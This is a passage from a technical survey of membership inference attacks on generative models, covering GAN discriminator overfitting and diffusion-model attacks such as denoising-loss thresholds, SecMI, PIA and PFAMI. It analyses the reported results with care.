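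A discriminator can overfit even a large training set. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018), which introduced the BigGAN model, reports overfitting in a discriminator trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. The paper also found that the generated images looked clearly different from their nearest training images. Checking a generator's output for copies is therefore a poor test of what its discriminator has memorised.

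A discriminator's total loss on validation data can be the same whether or not it has memorised its training images. *Stop Throwing Away Discriminators! Re-using Adversaries for Test-Time Training* (2021) compares two discriminators for which this loss was equal. One gave the same output for every input, while the other had memorised its real training images and labelled unseen real ones fake.

Karras and colleagues proposed two measures of overfitting. Both use averages over 256 images, and both run from 0 for no overfitting to 1 for complete overfitting:

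r_v = (mean training logit − mean validation logit) / (mean training logit − mean generated logit)

r_t = mean of sign(training logit)

Suppose the mean logits are 2.0 on training images, −1.0 on validation images and −2.0 on generated images. Then r_v = 3/4 = 0.75, so the validation mean lies three-quarters of the way from the training mean to the generated mean. r_t is the average sign of the training logits, with each positive logit counted as +1 and each negative one as −1. If 80% of training images have positive logits and the rest have negative ones, r_t = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

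For membership inference, r_v is the more useful measure because its numerator is the average difference between members and non-members. A high r_t can result from a poor generator alone. If training and validation images both averaged 2.0, r_t might be close to 1 while r_v was 0, and the attack would have no difference in average score to exploit. But r_v doesn't determine the attack's success, since it doesn't account for how much scores vary within each group. If the logits in the example follow bell curves, the AUC is 0.98 with a standard deviation of 1 and 0.66 with a standard deviation of 5.

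Their remedy, adaptive discriminator augmentation, randomly flips, shifts, rotates, rescales and recolours every image, real or generated, before the discriminator receives it. Each transformation happens with probability p. Every four batches, the training program raises p if r_t is above a target of 0.6 and lowers it if r_t is below. The generator still learns to make upright images as long as the program skips the rotations often enough, because upright images then remain the most common. Karras and colleagues advise keeping p below 0.8.

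With this scheme, the logits of real and generated images kept overlapping for every size of training set. On 1,336 portraits from a museum's collection, the Fréchet inception distance (a measure of image quality on which lower is better) fell from 57.3 to 18.2. But with 2,000 faces, p rose almost to 1, and image quality declined once p passed about 0.5. Making the discriminator smaller did not prevent overfitting and generally made the images worse. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), a survey, repeats the finding that augmentation stopped overfitting even on small datasets. Karras and colleagues aimed to improve image quality and did not run a membership attack. A smaller gap should make such an attack harder, but a model can reach the r_t target and still have a gap.

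### What else moves the score

Even when a discriminator has memorised its training images, an image's score also depends on the generator's faults. If the generator produces faces with hats 100 times too rarely, the ideal logit for a real photograph with a hat is log 100, or about 4.6, whether or not it is a member. For a kind of image that the generator produces at the right rate, the ideal logit is 0, so memorisation has to add more than 4.6 to a member's logit before it outranks a non-member with a hat. Rare kinds of image are probably the worst affected, since generators tend to miss them. A single threshold ignores these differences, so later attacks calibrate the score for each record.

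### Critics and autoencoders

In some GANs, such as the Wasserstein GAN, the discriminator outputs a score that is not a probability. The Wasserstein GAN's discriminator, called a critic, is trained to maximise its mean output on real images minus its mean output on generated ones. Adding 100 to every output leaves this difference unchanged, so a score of 0 has no particular meaning. The attacker therefore has to find a threshold from known examples or rank the candidates.

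The critic must also be 1-Lipschitz (the smoothness condition above with K = 1), so its outputs on two images can differ by no more than the distance between them. This limits memorisation, but photographs are usually far apart in pixel space, so the critic can still score training images quite differently from other images. In the Gaussian example of Arora and colleagues, two random draws are typically about 1.4 apart. Unless the sample is enormous, the best 1-Lipschitz critic's average output on the sample still differs from its average over the whole distribution by at least 1.1.

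The method of enforcing the condition also matters. The first Wasserstein GANs clipped every weight to a small range, and Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) showed in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* that this pushes the critic towards very simple functions. They replaced clipping with a penalty on slopes that differ from 1, which lets the critic learn more complicated functions. When they trained on only 1,000 handwritten digits, the critic's losses on training and validation images moved apart, much as in an ordinary GAN.

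BEGAN's autoencoding discriminator leaked least in the 2017 tests. *BEGAN* (Berthelot, Schumm and Metz, 2017) defines the discriminator's score as its error in reconstructing an image, so a low score suggests membership. Training lowers the error on real images and, with a variable weight, raises it on generated ones. The program adjusts that weight to keep the average error on generated images at a fixed fraction γ of the average error on real ones. If γ is 0.5 and real images average an error of 0.10, generated images average 0.05. This keeps the discriminator from getting far ahead of the generator, whereas an ordinary discriminator's confidence can keep rising. Most of the BEGAN experiments also compressed each image to 64 numbers, which leaves little room for the details of individual photographs. Either the adjusted weight or the compression might explain the weak attack results, but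 nobody seems to have tested them separately.

### The generalisation gap and leakage

*Preserving Privacy in GANs Against Membership Inference Attack* (2023) attributes the success of the discriminator attack to a large generalisation gap, the difference between the discriminator's performance on training images and on other real ones. An argument adapted from Yeom and colleagues proves one direction of this link, that a gap gives the attacker an advantage. If an attacker answers "member" with probability D(x), the TPR is the mean of D over members and the FPR is its mean over non-members. The advantage, TPR minus FPR, is therefore the difference between the two means. For example, means of 0.9 and 0.6 give an advantage of 0.3.

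*Generalization in Generative Adversarial Networks* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) uses differential privacy to bound the generalisation gap. A training algorithm is ε-differentially private if changing one training record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. Changing one record then has a limited effect on the average loss at any image, so the gap is at most e^ε − 1 when the loss lies between 0 and 1. This bound is 0.105 for ε = 0.1, but for ε = 1 it is 1.72, which is uninformative because the gap can't exceed 1. The theorem shows that strong privacy implies a small gap, but not that a small gap implies privacy.

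Wu and colleagues also measured both quantities. They trained DCGANs for 400 epochs on half of the web face collection that Hayes and colleagues used, and on 22,383 patches of breast cancer tissue, then thresholded the discriminator's output.

| Training method | Gap, faces | AUC, faces | Gap, tissue | AUC, tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.581 | 0.729 | 0.138 | 0.531 |
| Ordinary loss, weight clipping | 0.113 | 0.501 | 0.053 | 0.502 |
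| Ordinary loss, spectral normalisation | 0.106 | 0.506 | 0.124 | 0.508 |
| Wasserstein loss, weight clipping | 0.042 | 0.512 | 0.045 | 0.513 |
| Wasserstein loss, spectral normalisation | 0.017 | 0.505 | 0.013 | 0.507 |
| Wasserstein loss, gradient penalty | 0.031 | 0.503 | 0.017 | 0.504 |

The attack was by far the strongest where the gap was largest, but among the smaller gaps, a larger gap did not always mean a higher AUC. Spectral normalisation rescales the weights to limit how steeply the output can change. On tissue, it hardly changed the gap, yet the AUC fell from 0.531 to 0.508.

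The table also makes Wasserstein critics look safer than they are. Chen and colleagues had much more success against critics trained with a gradient penalty, so the constraint evidently does not protect members in every setting.

Lin and colleagues object that a small gap in the discriminator's loss says nothing about the generator. A discriminator that always outputs 0 has no gap, however bad the generated images are. This is no problem for predicting the discriminator attack, since a constant output reveals no members. It does matter when the attacker has only generated samples, and for that case they derived a different limit. Let r be the total variation distance between real and generated images, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of images. Then TPR ≤ FPR + r, and

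AUC ≤ 1/2 + r − r²/2

With r = 0.1, the AUC cannot exceed 0.595, but the TPR at 1% FPR could still be as high as 11%. Their limit on r for a GAN shrinks as m^(−1/4) when the other sources of error are negligible, so halving it takes 16 times as many training images. This result and their formula for the best attack score rely on the same assumption about training, which they consider unlikely to hold in practice.

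### A test on generated music

Chow and colleagues' attacks on MuseGAN performed near chance, which shows that long training does not guarantee a gap. They used the Composer version, in which the five instruments share a random input, and trained it on the Lakh Pianoroll Dataset, a collection of music stored as grids of notes. They attacked copies of each model saved at regular intervals during training, so their results show whether leakage grew.

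The attack on Chow and colleagues' models did not keep improving as training went on. For the model trained on half the data, the share of members among the top n samples stayed between 49.6% and 51.2% over 20,000 rounds, where guessing gives 49.7%. For the model trained on a tenth of the data, where guessing gives 10.1%, the share was 12.1% after 20,000 rounds, peaked at 13.4% after 80,000 and fell to 10.8% after 200,000. If the discriminator had been steadily memorising its training set, the share should have kept rising, as it did for the image models of Hayes and colleagues. Chow and colleagues call the second model "overfitted" because of how they trained it, but the attack results give little evidence that its discriminator had overfitted.

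Their suggestion that music is too repetitive for the attack fits the smoothness argument, since a smooth discriminator cannot give very different scores to nearly identical pieces. Wu and colleagues explain their weaker results on tissue similarly. The red channel had a standard deviation of 0.085 in the tissue patches, compared with 0.249 in the faces. Neither study varied the similarity of the training records while keeping everything else fixed, so the explanation remains a plausible guess.

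## Denoising loss as an attack score (early 2023)

A diffusion model has no discriminator for an attacker to copy, but its training loss can serve as a score instead. Three groups published attacks based on this idea in January and February 2023. The simplest version has six steps:

1. Choose a timestep t and a threshold τ.
2. Draw Gaussian noise ε, one value for each value in the candidate record x.
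3. Form the noisy record x_t = √ᾱ_t·x + √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε.
4. Give x_t and t to the model and read the predicted noise, ε_θ(x_t, t).
5. Compute the squared error L(x, t, ε) = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖².
6. Answer "member" if the error is below τ.

*Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models* (Matsumoto, Miura and Yanai, 2023) calls the denoising-loss attack white-box, but the attack uses only the network's outputs, so grey-box access is enough.

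Training lowers the denoising loss on members, but the noisy version the attacker tests almost certainly never appeared in training. Suppose training made 2,500 passes through the data and, on each pass, picked one of 1,000 timesteps at random for each image. Each image would then appear at t = 100 about 2.5 times, with different noise each time. If a member has a low loss at that timestep, the network must have learned something about the image from the thousands of other noisy versions.

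### Why one image has many losses

A classifier has a single loss for an image and its label. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) point out in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* that a diffusion model's loss for an image, L(x, t, ε), also depends on the timestep t and the noise ε. The table lists invented losses per colour value for three images at one timestep, with the spread between noise draws exaggerated.

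| Image | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street scene, member | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.019 | 0.030 | 0.026 |
| Street scene, non-member | 0.029 | 0.038 | 0.024 | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.032 |
| Clear sky, non-member | 0.012 | 0.017 | 0.014 | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0.015 |

An attacker who takes one draw per image might get a loss of 0.034 for the member and 0.024 for the other street scene, and rank them in the wrong order. The member has the lower loss in 19 of the 25 ways to pair a draw from each image, and it also has the lower average. Averaging K independent draws divides the variance by K. A single loss for either street scene has a standard deviation of about 0.006, so an average of 20 draws would have a standard deviation of about 0.0013, well below the gap of 0.006 between the two images.

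The clear-sky image has a low loss because it is easy to denoise, so averaging over more noise draws doesn't correct its wrong ranking.

For a plain threshold, this second problem seems to be larger. Do and Alabi used a single draw against a CIFAR-10 model with 25,000 members and got an AUC of 0.844 and a TPR of 6.6% at 1% FPR. Joseph and Hoshen (2026), in *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models*, averaged 20 draws against their own CIFAR-10 model, also with 25,000 members, and got 0.854 and 7.4%. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but Joseph and Hoshen also varied the number of queries from 3 to 45 on eight models, and the average TPR at 1% FPR stayed near 4%. One draw may already be fairly stable, since the loss of a CIFAR-10 image sums over 3,072 colour values. Even at the best noise level for Joseph and Hoshen's CIFAR-10 model,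 the loss distributions of members and non-members overlapped by 45%, which they attribute to differences in difficulty.

Averaging can help much more when the attacker also corrects for how hard each image is to denoise. Nasr and colleagues did so with LiRA's comparison to other models. They then averaged over up to 20 noise draws and, because training had flipped images at random, over each image and its mirror image. Together these changes raised the TPR at 0.1% FPR from 7% to 44%.

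### Scores at every timestep

Hu and Pang (2023), in *Membership Inference of Diffusion Models*, measured the loss across the whole range of noise levels. They trained four kinds of diffusion model on 1,000 faces from FFHQ, a collection of photographs from Flickr, at 64 × 64 pixels. Training ran for 500,000 steps, or at least 500 passes through the set. They attacked the checkpoint with the best image quality, using all 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. The table gives their results for the model of Ho and colleagues, with timesteps numbered from 0 to 999.

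| Timestep | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at "0.01%" FPR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.4% | 21.1% | 78.3% |
| 200 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 500 | 99.5% | 72.5% | 99.3% |
| 600 | 18.8% | 2.3% | 81.2% |
| 800 | 2.5% | 0.3% | 52.8% |
| 999 | 1.7% | 0.0% | 52.5% |

At t = 200, every member had a lower loss than every non-member. At t = 600, a person can no longer make out the face in the noisy image, but the attack was right 81% of the time. Hu and Pang conclude that roughly the less noisy two-thirds of the range gives a strong membership signal. They attribute the weaker result at t = 0 to unstable training at the first step.

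In the third column, an FPR of 0.01% means no false positives, because one false positive among 1,000 non-members is already 0.1%. At t = 800, three members had lower losses than any non-member. A random ordering would put at least three members first about one time in eight, though Hu and Pang describe the result as 30 times better than random guessing. At t = 600, 23 members had lower losses than any non-member, which would happen by chance less than once in eight million tries.

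They tested a second score, the likelihood the model assigns to an image. A diffusion model can turn an image into noise along a deterministic path. The log-likelihood is the log-density of the noise at the end of the path, corrected for how much the path stretches or compresses the space around the image. A high value suggests membership. This score combines information from all noise levels, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a timestep.

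The likelihood attack did not consistently beat the loss attack. Against the model of Ho and colleagues, the likelihood attack identified 89% of members at 1% FPR, while the loss attack at t = 200 identified all of them. Against SMLD, an older design whose timesteps run from the most noise to the least, the likelihood attack identified every member, while the loss attack identified 91.7% at t = 800. Hu and Pang assumed the attacker could obtain likelihoods from the model, which is more than the loss attack requires.

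They repeated both attacks on an SMLD model trained on 1,000 retina photographs. The attack using the loss at t = 800 identified 72.2% of members at 1% FPR, and the attack using the likelihood identified all of them. They used only photographs showing diabetic retinopathy, so recognising the disease should not have helped the attacks, whereas it may have helped in Hayes and colleagues' retina test.

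### Finding the best timestep

Nasr and colleagues ran a similar sweep on a larger training set. They trained 16 models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and computed the loss of every image under every model at all 1,000 timesteps. They used LiRA to infer membership from these losses and recorded the TPR at 1% FPR for each timestep. Timesteps between 50 and 300 worked best, and at t = 100 the attack identified 71% of members.

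The 71% depends on the comparison with other models, not just on the denoising loss. Joseph and Hoshen's plain threshold caught 7.4% on a similar CIFAR-10 model. *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (2026) still uses the same timestep, including the loss at t = 100 among its membership signals.

Nasr and colleagues conjecture that the middle timesteps are a "Goldilocks zone". If t is too small, the noisy image is close to the original, and predicting the noise is easy whether or not the image is a member. If t is too large, the noisy image is close to pure noise, and the task is too hard for any image.

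This explanation fits the task of recovering the image better than the task of predicting the noise. At t = 1000 on the schedule of Ho and colleagues, a network could return its input unchanged and have a squared error below 0.0001 per colour value, because the input is almost entirely noise. At t = 1, the noise has a weight of 0.01, or about one brightness level out of 256, which is hard to separate from the image's own texture. So the noise is hard to predict at small t and easy at large t, while for the image it is the other way round. The two errors are proportional:

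‖x − x̂‖² = ((1 − ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t) · ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

Here x̂ is the clean image implied by the predicted noise. At a fixed t the factor in front is the same for every image, so both errors rank the candidates identically. The main point of the conjecture survives, which is that near either end the difficulty of the task hardly depends on membership. (In theory an ideal denoiser would reveal most at the smallest timesteps, but real networks usually don't behave that way.)

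The best timestep for the attack depends on the model's noise schedule. Matsumoto and colleagues tested the loss at every 25th timestep on models with two schedules. The AUC peaked at t = 350 with a cosine schedule, which adds noise more slowly at first, and at t = 200 with the linear schedule of Ho and colleagues. In both cases ᾱ_t was about 0.7, which gives the image a weight of 0.84 and the noise a weight of 0.55. An attacker reusing a setting from another model should therefore match ᾱ_t rather than t.

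The best amount of noise for the attack also depends on which error training minimises. Joseph and Hoshen trained nine models on CIFAR-100, a collection like CIFAR-10 with more classes, varying both this error and what the network outputs. The choice of output made little difference. Members stood out best where the image's squared weight was about 7.4 times the noise's if training minimised the error in the noise. If training minimised the error in the clean image, the best ratio was about 0.5, so the attacker needed much noisier inputs.

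Averaging the loss over all timesteps avoids having to choose one, but it weakened the attack. With the cosine schedule, Matsumoto and colleagues got an AUC of 0.597 on celebrity faces by averaging, compared with 0.636 at the single best timestep. On CIFAR-10, the AUCs were 0.535 and 0.552. Most likely, the average includes many timesteps where the loss carries little information about membership but still varies from image to image.

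### Small training sets and many passes

Hu and Pang's perfect results did not hold for larger training sets. At t = 200, the loss attack identified 100% of members at 10% FPR with 1,000 training faces, more than 65% with 10,000 and about 15% with 30,000. The likelihood attack's performance fell to nearly chance with 30,000. Hu and Pang trained every model for 500,000 steps, so each face in the largest set was also used one-thirtieth as often as a face in the smallest. The experiment can't separate the effect of more data from the effect of using each face less often.

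Matsumoto and colleagues' experiment has the same difficulty. They trained on 12,000, 6,000 and 600 images and adjusted the number of passes so that each model processed the same total number of images, which for their diffusion model meant about 500, 1,000 and 10,000 passes. When they kept 12,000 images and varied only the passes, from 300 to 700, the AUC rose roughly linearly, so the number of passes affects the AUC even when the training set size is fixed.

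Nasr and colleagues followed the effect over a much longer run. The attack's TPR at 1% FPR rose from 5% after their models had processed 5 million training images to 99% after 102 million. With 25,000 images in the training set, these totals are about 200 and 4,100 passes. An image that a model had processed more than 2,000 times was always identifiable. This amount of training is not unusual for CIFAR-10. OpenAI's public CIFAR-10 model processed 64 million images, and at that point the attack identified more than 95% of members.

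The plain loss also becomes a better attack score with more training, but from a much lower level. In Joseph and Hoshen's tests on CIFAR-10, its AUC rose from 0.707 after about 2,000 passes to 0.854 after 4,000, and its TPR at 1% FPR from 2.8% to 7.4%. On two other datasets, with 50,000 training images each and 4,000 passes, the AUC was about 0.88 without random flips during training and 0.64 with them.

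Some images are far easier to identify as members than others. Nasr and colleagues found that the easiest were visual outliers, unlike anything else in CIFAR-10, while the hardest all had an identical copy elsewhere in the dataset. If only one of the two copies is in the training set, the model still gives both the same loss, and it isn't useful to ask which one is the member.

These models were all over-trained on tiny datasets by the standards of commercial image generators. Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, was trained on 160 million images, and the plain denoising loss mostly fails as an attack score on pretrained models of that kind.

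### Diffusion models compared with GANs

Two of the three early studies also attacked GANs, with opposite results. Matsumoto and colleagues found diffusion models at least as resistant as GANs, while Nasr and colleagues found diffusion models significantly less private.

Matsumoto and colleagues compared a diffusion model called DDIM with DCGAN. DDIM trains on the same loss as the model of Ho and colleagues but generates images in fewer steps. They scored candidates for DDIM by the loss at t = 350, and candidates for DCGAN by the target's own discriminator. With 12,000 training images from CIFAR-10, the AUC was 0.552 for DDIM and 0.778 for DCGAN. The GAN was a poor one, however. Its Fréchet inception distance (FID), on which lower is better, was 68, against 14 for DDIM, and they noticed many strange images among its samples. The faces make a fairer comparison:

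| Training faces | DDIM AUC | DDIM TPR at 1% FPR | DCGAN AUC | DCGAN TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 0.635 | 2.9% | 0.699 | 2.6% |
| 6,000 | 0.973 | 65.3% | 0.776 | 8.3% |
| 600 | 1.000 | 100% | 0.940 | 19.8% |

When trained on 12,000 faces, DDIM leaked slightly less than DCGAN by AUC. With 6,000 faces and twice as many training passes, it leaked far more by either measure.

An attacker with access only to generated samples scored each candidate by its distance to the nearest sample. This did no better than guessing against either model when trained on 6,000 or 12,000 images. With 600 faces, the attack had an AUC of 0.762 against DDIM and 0.524 against DCGAN. The diffusion model's samples can therefore also reveal membership, but only after extreme over-training.

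Nasr and colleagues trained 256 GANs for each of three architectures, each GAN on a random half of CIFAR-10, and applied LiRA to the discriminator's loss. At 0.1% FPR they identified fewer than 30% of members, against about 50% for diffusion models. They think the difference may arise because a diffusion model trains directly on reconstructing its training images, while a GAN's generator never receives them and learns only from the discriminator's gradients. That is a sensible reason to expect more memorisation from diffusion models, but their diffusion models had also trained for long enough to leak heavily. The results of Matsumoto and colleagues suggest the comparison might have come out differently with fewer passes over the training data.

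### Image quality and leakage

Nasr and colleagues also attacked their diffusion models at intervals during training and plotted the results against FID. As the images improved, the TPR at 1% FPR rose from 7% to nearly 100%. This concerned them because it suggests that better future diffusion models may be even less private.

The curve is weaker evidence for that prediction than it appears, because quality and the number of passes rose together in this experiment, and passes alone could explain the leakage. When quality improves because of more data, leakage falls. The FID of Hu and Pang's model improved from 57.9 with 1,000 faces to 24.1 with 30,000, while the attack got much weaker. In the tests of Matsumoto and colleagues, DDIM's FID on faces improved from 33.9 with 600 training images to 13.9 with 12,000, and the attack's AUC fell from 1.000 to 0.635. A developer who keeps training on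 a fixed set of images to improve the samples does face the trade-off that Nasr and colleagues describe, but one who can collect more images may get better samples and less leakage at the same time.

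## Scores that reduce the effect of random noise (2023–2025)

From 2023, several groups designed scores to stop random noise from hiding the small gap between members' and non-members' denoising losses. Some avoid drawing noise at random, and others compare an image with altered copies of itself. Most of these scores work better than the plain loss, but removing randomness seems to explain only part of the improvement.

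### GAN attacks on a diffusion model

*Are Diffusion Models Vulnerable to Membership Inference Attacks?* first tried attacks designed for older generative models, to test whether attackers needed new scores. The researchers trained Ho and colleagues' diffusion model on half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and kept the other half as non-members. To run the attack of Hayes and colleagues, they trained a GAN as a stand-in for the diffusion model and scored candidates with the GAN's discriminator.

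This attack had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.544. The ASR was 0.532 for an attack that looks for images the generator produces too often, 0.507 for the nearest-sample score of Chen and colleagues, and 0.505 for the Monte Carlo score of Hilprecht and colleagues. With 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members, a score unrelated to membership would have an average ASR of about 0.503, so these figures make the attacks look slightly better than they are.

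The size of the training set is part of the explanation, since earlier studies often trained on a tenth of a collection or less. The diffusion model's samples were also hardly closer to its members than to other images, so they gave an attacker with only samples very little evidence of membership. The Fréchet inception distance from 25,000 samples was 9.66 to the members and 9.85 to the non-members.

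### SecMI

The same researchers then proposed SecMI, short for Step-wise Error Comparing Membership Inference, which uses the network's own predictions in place of random noise. It borrows the update rule of DDIM, which can move an image between noise levels without any fresh randomness. The network predicts the noise e in the current image x_t, and this prediction implies a clean image:

x̂ = (x_t − √(1−ᾱ_t)·e) / √ᾱ_t

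The attacker then mixes x̂ and e again with the weights of a neighbouring timestep s:

x_s = √ᾱ_s·x̂ + √(1−ᾱ_s)·e

If s is larger than t, the image becomes noisier, and if s is smaller, it becomes cleaner. The attack score, which the researchers call the t-error, takes four steps:

1. Start from the candidate image and apply the update repeatedly until it reaches timestep t. Call the result x̃_t.
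2. Apply the update once more, to timestep t + 1.
3. Ask the network for a new prediction there, and use it to step back to t.
4. Compute the squared difference between the returned image and x̃_t. Answer "member" if it is at or below the threshold.

In the experiments, t was 100 and each update covered ten timesteps, so reaching t took ten queries. Stepping forward and back took two more.

We can simplify the t-error by substituting one update into the other. Let e_t be the prediction at x̃_t and e_{t+1} the prediction one step further on. The returned image differs from x̃_t by c·(e_t − e_{t+1}), where c depends only on the noise schedule. The t-error is therefore

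c²·‖e_t − e_{t+1}‖²

Since c is the same for every image, SecMI ranks candidates by how much the network's noise prediction changes between neighbouring timesteps, without using the true noise.

The researchers justify the t-error as an approximation to the model's training error, and prove that the two converge as the network's noise predictions become perfect. But in that limit every image has zero loss, so members no longer differ from non-members. The proof therefore does not establish that the t-error ranks images well under a real, imperfect network. The evidence for that comes from experiments on four collections of small photographs, with half of each collection as members:

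| Collection | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.881 | 9.1% | 0.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.868 | 9.3% | 0.46% |
| STL10-U | 0.881 | 10.9% | 0.73% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.894 | 12.7% | 0.69% |

SecMI's average AUC is 0.881 and its average ASR is 0.810, both far above those of the GAN attacks. Its results at low false-positive rates are less impressive. If the insurer from the first section used SecMI at 1% FPR on 10,000 scans, 100 of them members, and the CIFAR-10 rates held, it would flag 9 members and 99 non-members, so only one flag in 12 would be correct. A second version of SecMI, which passes the errors to a neural-network classifier, does better.

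The attack does not need a very precise choice of t, and it worked on all four datasets for timesteps between 50 and 150. On CIFAR-10 it stayed effective with as few as three queries, because larger jumps between timesteps reach t in fewer steps. Developers often release a running average of a diffusion model's weights instead of the final weights, and the averaged weights leaked somewhat more under SecMI.

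### PIA

Twelve queries per image take a lot of computation when the model is large. *An Efficient Membership Inference Attack for the Diffusion Model by Proximal Initialization* (Kong, Duan and colleagues, 2023) introduces PIA, an attack that needs only two. PIA comes from a team that overlaps with SecMI's, and it also uses DDIM.

PIA uses the fact that a deterministic DDIM path adds the same noise at every timestep, only with different weights. Once the attacker has the image and one noise pattern, the whole path follows, so there is no need to climb it step by step. Kong and colleagues take the noise pattern from the network itself:

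1. Give the network the clean candidate x with the timestep set to 0, and read its prediction, ε_0 = ε_θ(x, 0).
2. Mix ε_0 into the image at a larger timestep t, as if it were an ordinary draw of noise.
3. Query the network again and measure how far its new prediction is from ε_0.

The score is

R = ‖ε_0 − ε_θ(√ᾱ_t·x + √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε_0, t)‖

and a low value suggests membership. Kong and colleagues chose timestep 0 because it is closest to the original image, where they expected the model to fit best.

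The prediction ε_0 may not resemble the noise used in training, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A variant called PIAN therefore rescales ε_0 before mixing it in, so that its average absolute value matches that of standard Gaussian noise, about 0.80. The formula printed in the paper inverts this factor, which would make the noise about 1.57 times too strong. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the rescaling is rough and recommend PIA as the safer default. PIAN often identifies more members than PIA at 1% FPR, but it did poorly on Stable Diffusion.

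PIA was also tested on text-to-speech models. One of these, Grad-TTS, produces a mel-spectrogram, a grid of sound frequencies over time, which another program turns into audio. On LibriTTS, a speech dataset, the plain loss had an AUC of 0.902 and identified 9.1% of members at 1% FPR. PIA reached 0.954 and 30.0%, again with two queries. SecMI reached 0.939 and 19.7% but needed 62 queries.

Two other speech models, DiffWave and FastDiff, output the sound wave directly and were much harder to attack. PIA's best AUCs against them were 0.524 and 0.544, compared with 0.996 against Grad-TTS on the same recordings. Kong and colleagues could not explain the difference by the number of weights, the number of timesteps or the length of the audio segments. They recommend models that output audio directly for privacy, but they tested only three models, so something else about Grad-TTS could account for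 the difference. Attacks on DiffWave and FastDiff became much stronger when the training set was smaller.

### How much randomness explains

Kong and colleagues attribute the plain loss's weakness to random noise, since the model may not fit a given random draw well. Averaging over many draws hardly helps a plain threshold, though it should fix that problem. In October 2026, Joseph and Hoshen compared the averaged loss with the newer scores. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results, with 20 draws for the plain loss, beside those of Kong and colleagues, who used a single draw.

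| Score | AUC, Kong and colleagues | TPR at 1% FPR, Kong and colleagues | AUC, Joseph and Hoshen | TPR at 1% FPR, Joseph and Hoshen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 0.847 | 6.9% | 0.854 | 7.4% |
| SecMI | 0.881 | 9.1% | 0.882 | 10.2% |
| PIA | 0.885 | 13.7% | 0.919 | 25.8% |
| PIAN | 0.878 | 31.2% | 0.893 | 30.9% |

Even with 20 draws, the plain loss did worse than PIA, which used two queries. So PIA must have some advantage besides being deterministic.

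PIA and SecMI may have an advantage because they compare two predictions for the same image. Suppose the network wrongly predicts the grain of a photograph as noise. The full error adds to the plain loss, but if the network makes much the same error at both timesteps, most of it cancels when the attacker subtracts one prediction from the other. The scores would then depend less on how hard each image is to denoise. Nobody has isolated this effect, and the choice of noise may matter too.

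PIA and SecMI have only a modest advantage over the averaged loss on harder targets. On Tiny ImageNet, Joseph and Hoshen got an AUC of 0.644 and a TPR of 2.9% at 1% FPR from the averaged loss. PIA raised these to 0.690 and 4.4%, while SecMI raised the AUC to 0.664 but did not improve the TPR.

### PFAMI

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Probabilistic Fluctuation based Membership Inference Attack for Diffusion Models*, compare the candidate image with altered copies. They expect a memorised training image to sit on a small local peak of the model's probability distribution. A slight crop moves the image off the peak, so its loss should rise. A non-member's loss should change less because the image is not on such a peak.

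Their attack, PFAMI, averages a weighted denoising loss over N timesteps, for both the candidate x and M altered copies x̃_1, …, x̃_M. Written in terms of this average loss L, the score is the mean relative increase:

(1/M)·Σ_j (L(x̃_j) − L(x)) / L(x)

A high score suggests membership. With M cropped copies and N timesteps, the attack takes (M + 1)·N queries. The basic version uses one cropped copy and ten timesteps between 0 and 500, so it takes 20 queries.

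The three images from the previous section show why this can help. The member street scene had an average loss of 0.026, the other street scene 0.032 and the clear sky 0.015. Suppose cropping raises these to 0.034, 0.033 and 0.0155. The increases are 31%, 3% and 3%, so only the member exceeds a threshold of 10%, even though the sky has the lowest loss.

On a diffusion model trained on 50,000 celebrity photographs, PFAMI had an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.741 for the threshold version of SecMI. At a 1% false positive rate, it identified 57% of members when it rotated the images, 47% when it cropped them, and 4% when it changed their colour saturation.

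The comparison with SecMI is not quite fair, because PFAMI used a reference model and SecMI did not. Fu and colleagues trained this model on a separate set of 50,000 celebrity photographs and used it to calibrate PFAMI's losses for difficulty. In their ablation tests, removing the altered copies from a version with a neural-network classifier lowered the AUC from 0.986 to 0.781, which suggests that the copies matter. But none of the tests removed the reference model, so we can't tell how much of PFAMI's lead comes from it.

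Fu and colleagues also argue that PFAMI detects memorisation in models that have not overfitted, meaning models whose loss on held-out images has not started to rise. In one experiment, that loss started to rise at about 300 passes through the data, and PFAMI was much more stable than SecMI before that point. But this definition of overfitting is narrower than the one based on generalisation error. A model's training loss can be well below its held-out loss while both are still falling, and an attacker can already use that gap.

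### Filtering out fine detail

Images differ in difficulty partly because some contain more fine detail. *Unveiling Impact of Frequency Components on Membership Inference Attacks for Diffusion Models* (Lian, Cai and Li, 2025) used the Fourier transform to split images into low frequencies, which carry the overall layout, and high frequencies, which carry edges and texture. Images with more high-frequency content tended to have higher errors whether or not they were members. On STL10-U, high frequencies made up 60% of the content of members that the plain-loss attack missed, compared with 41% for non-members that it wrongly flagged as members.

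Their remedy needs no extra queries and works with the plain loss, SecMI or PIA. Each of these scores amounts to a distance between an image the model predicts and a target image. Before measuring the distance, the attacker takes the Fourier transform of both images, multiplies every frequency component beyond a radius of 5 by 0.2, and transforms the results back.

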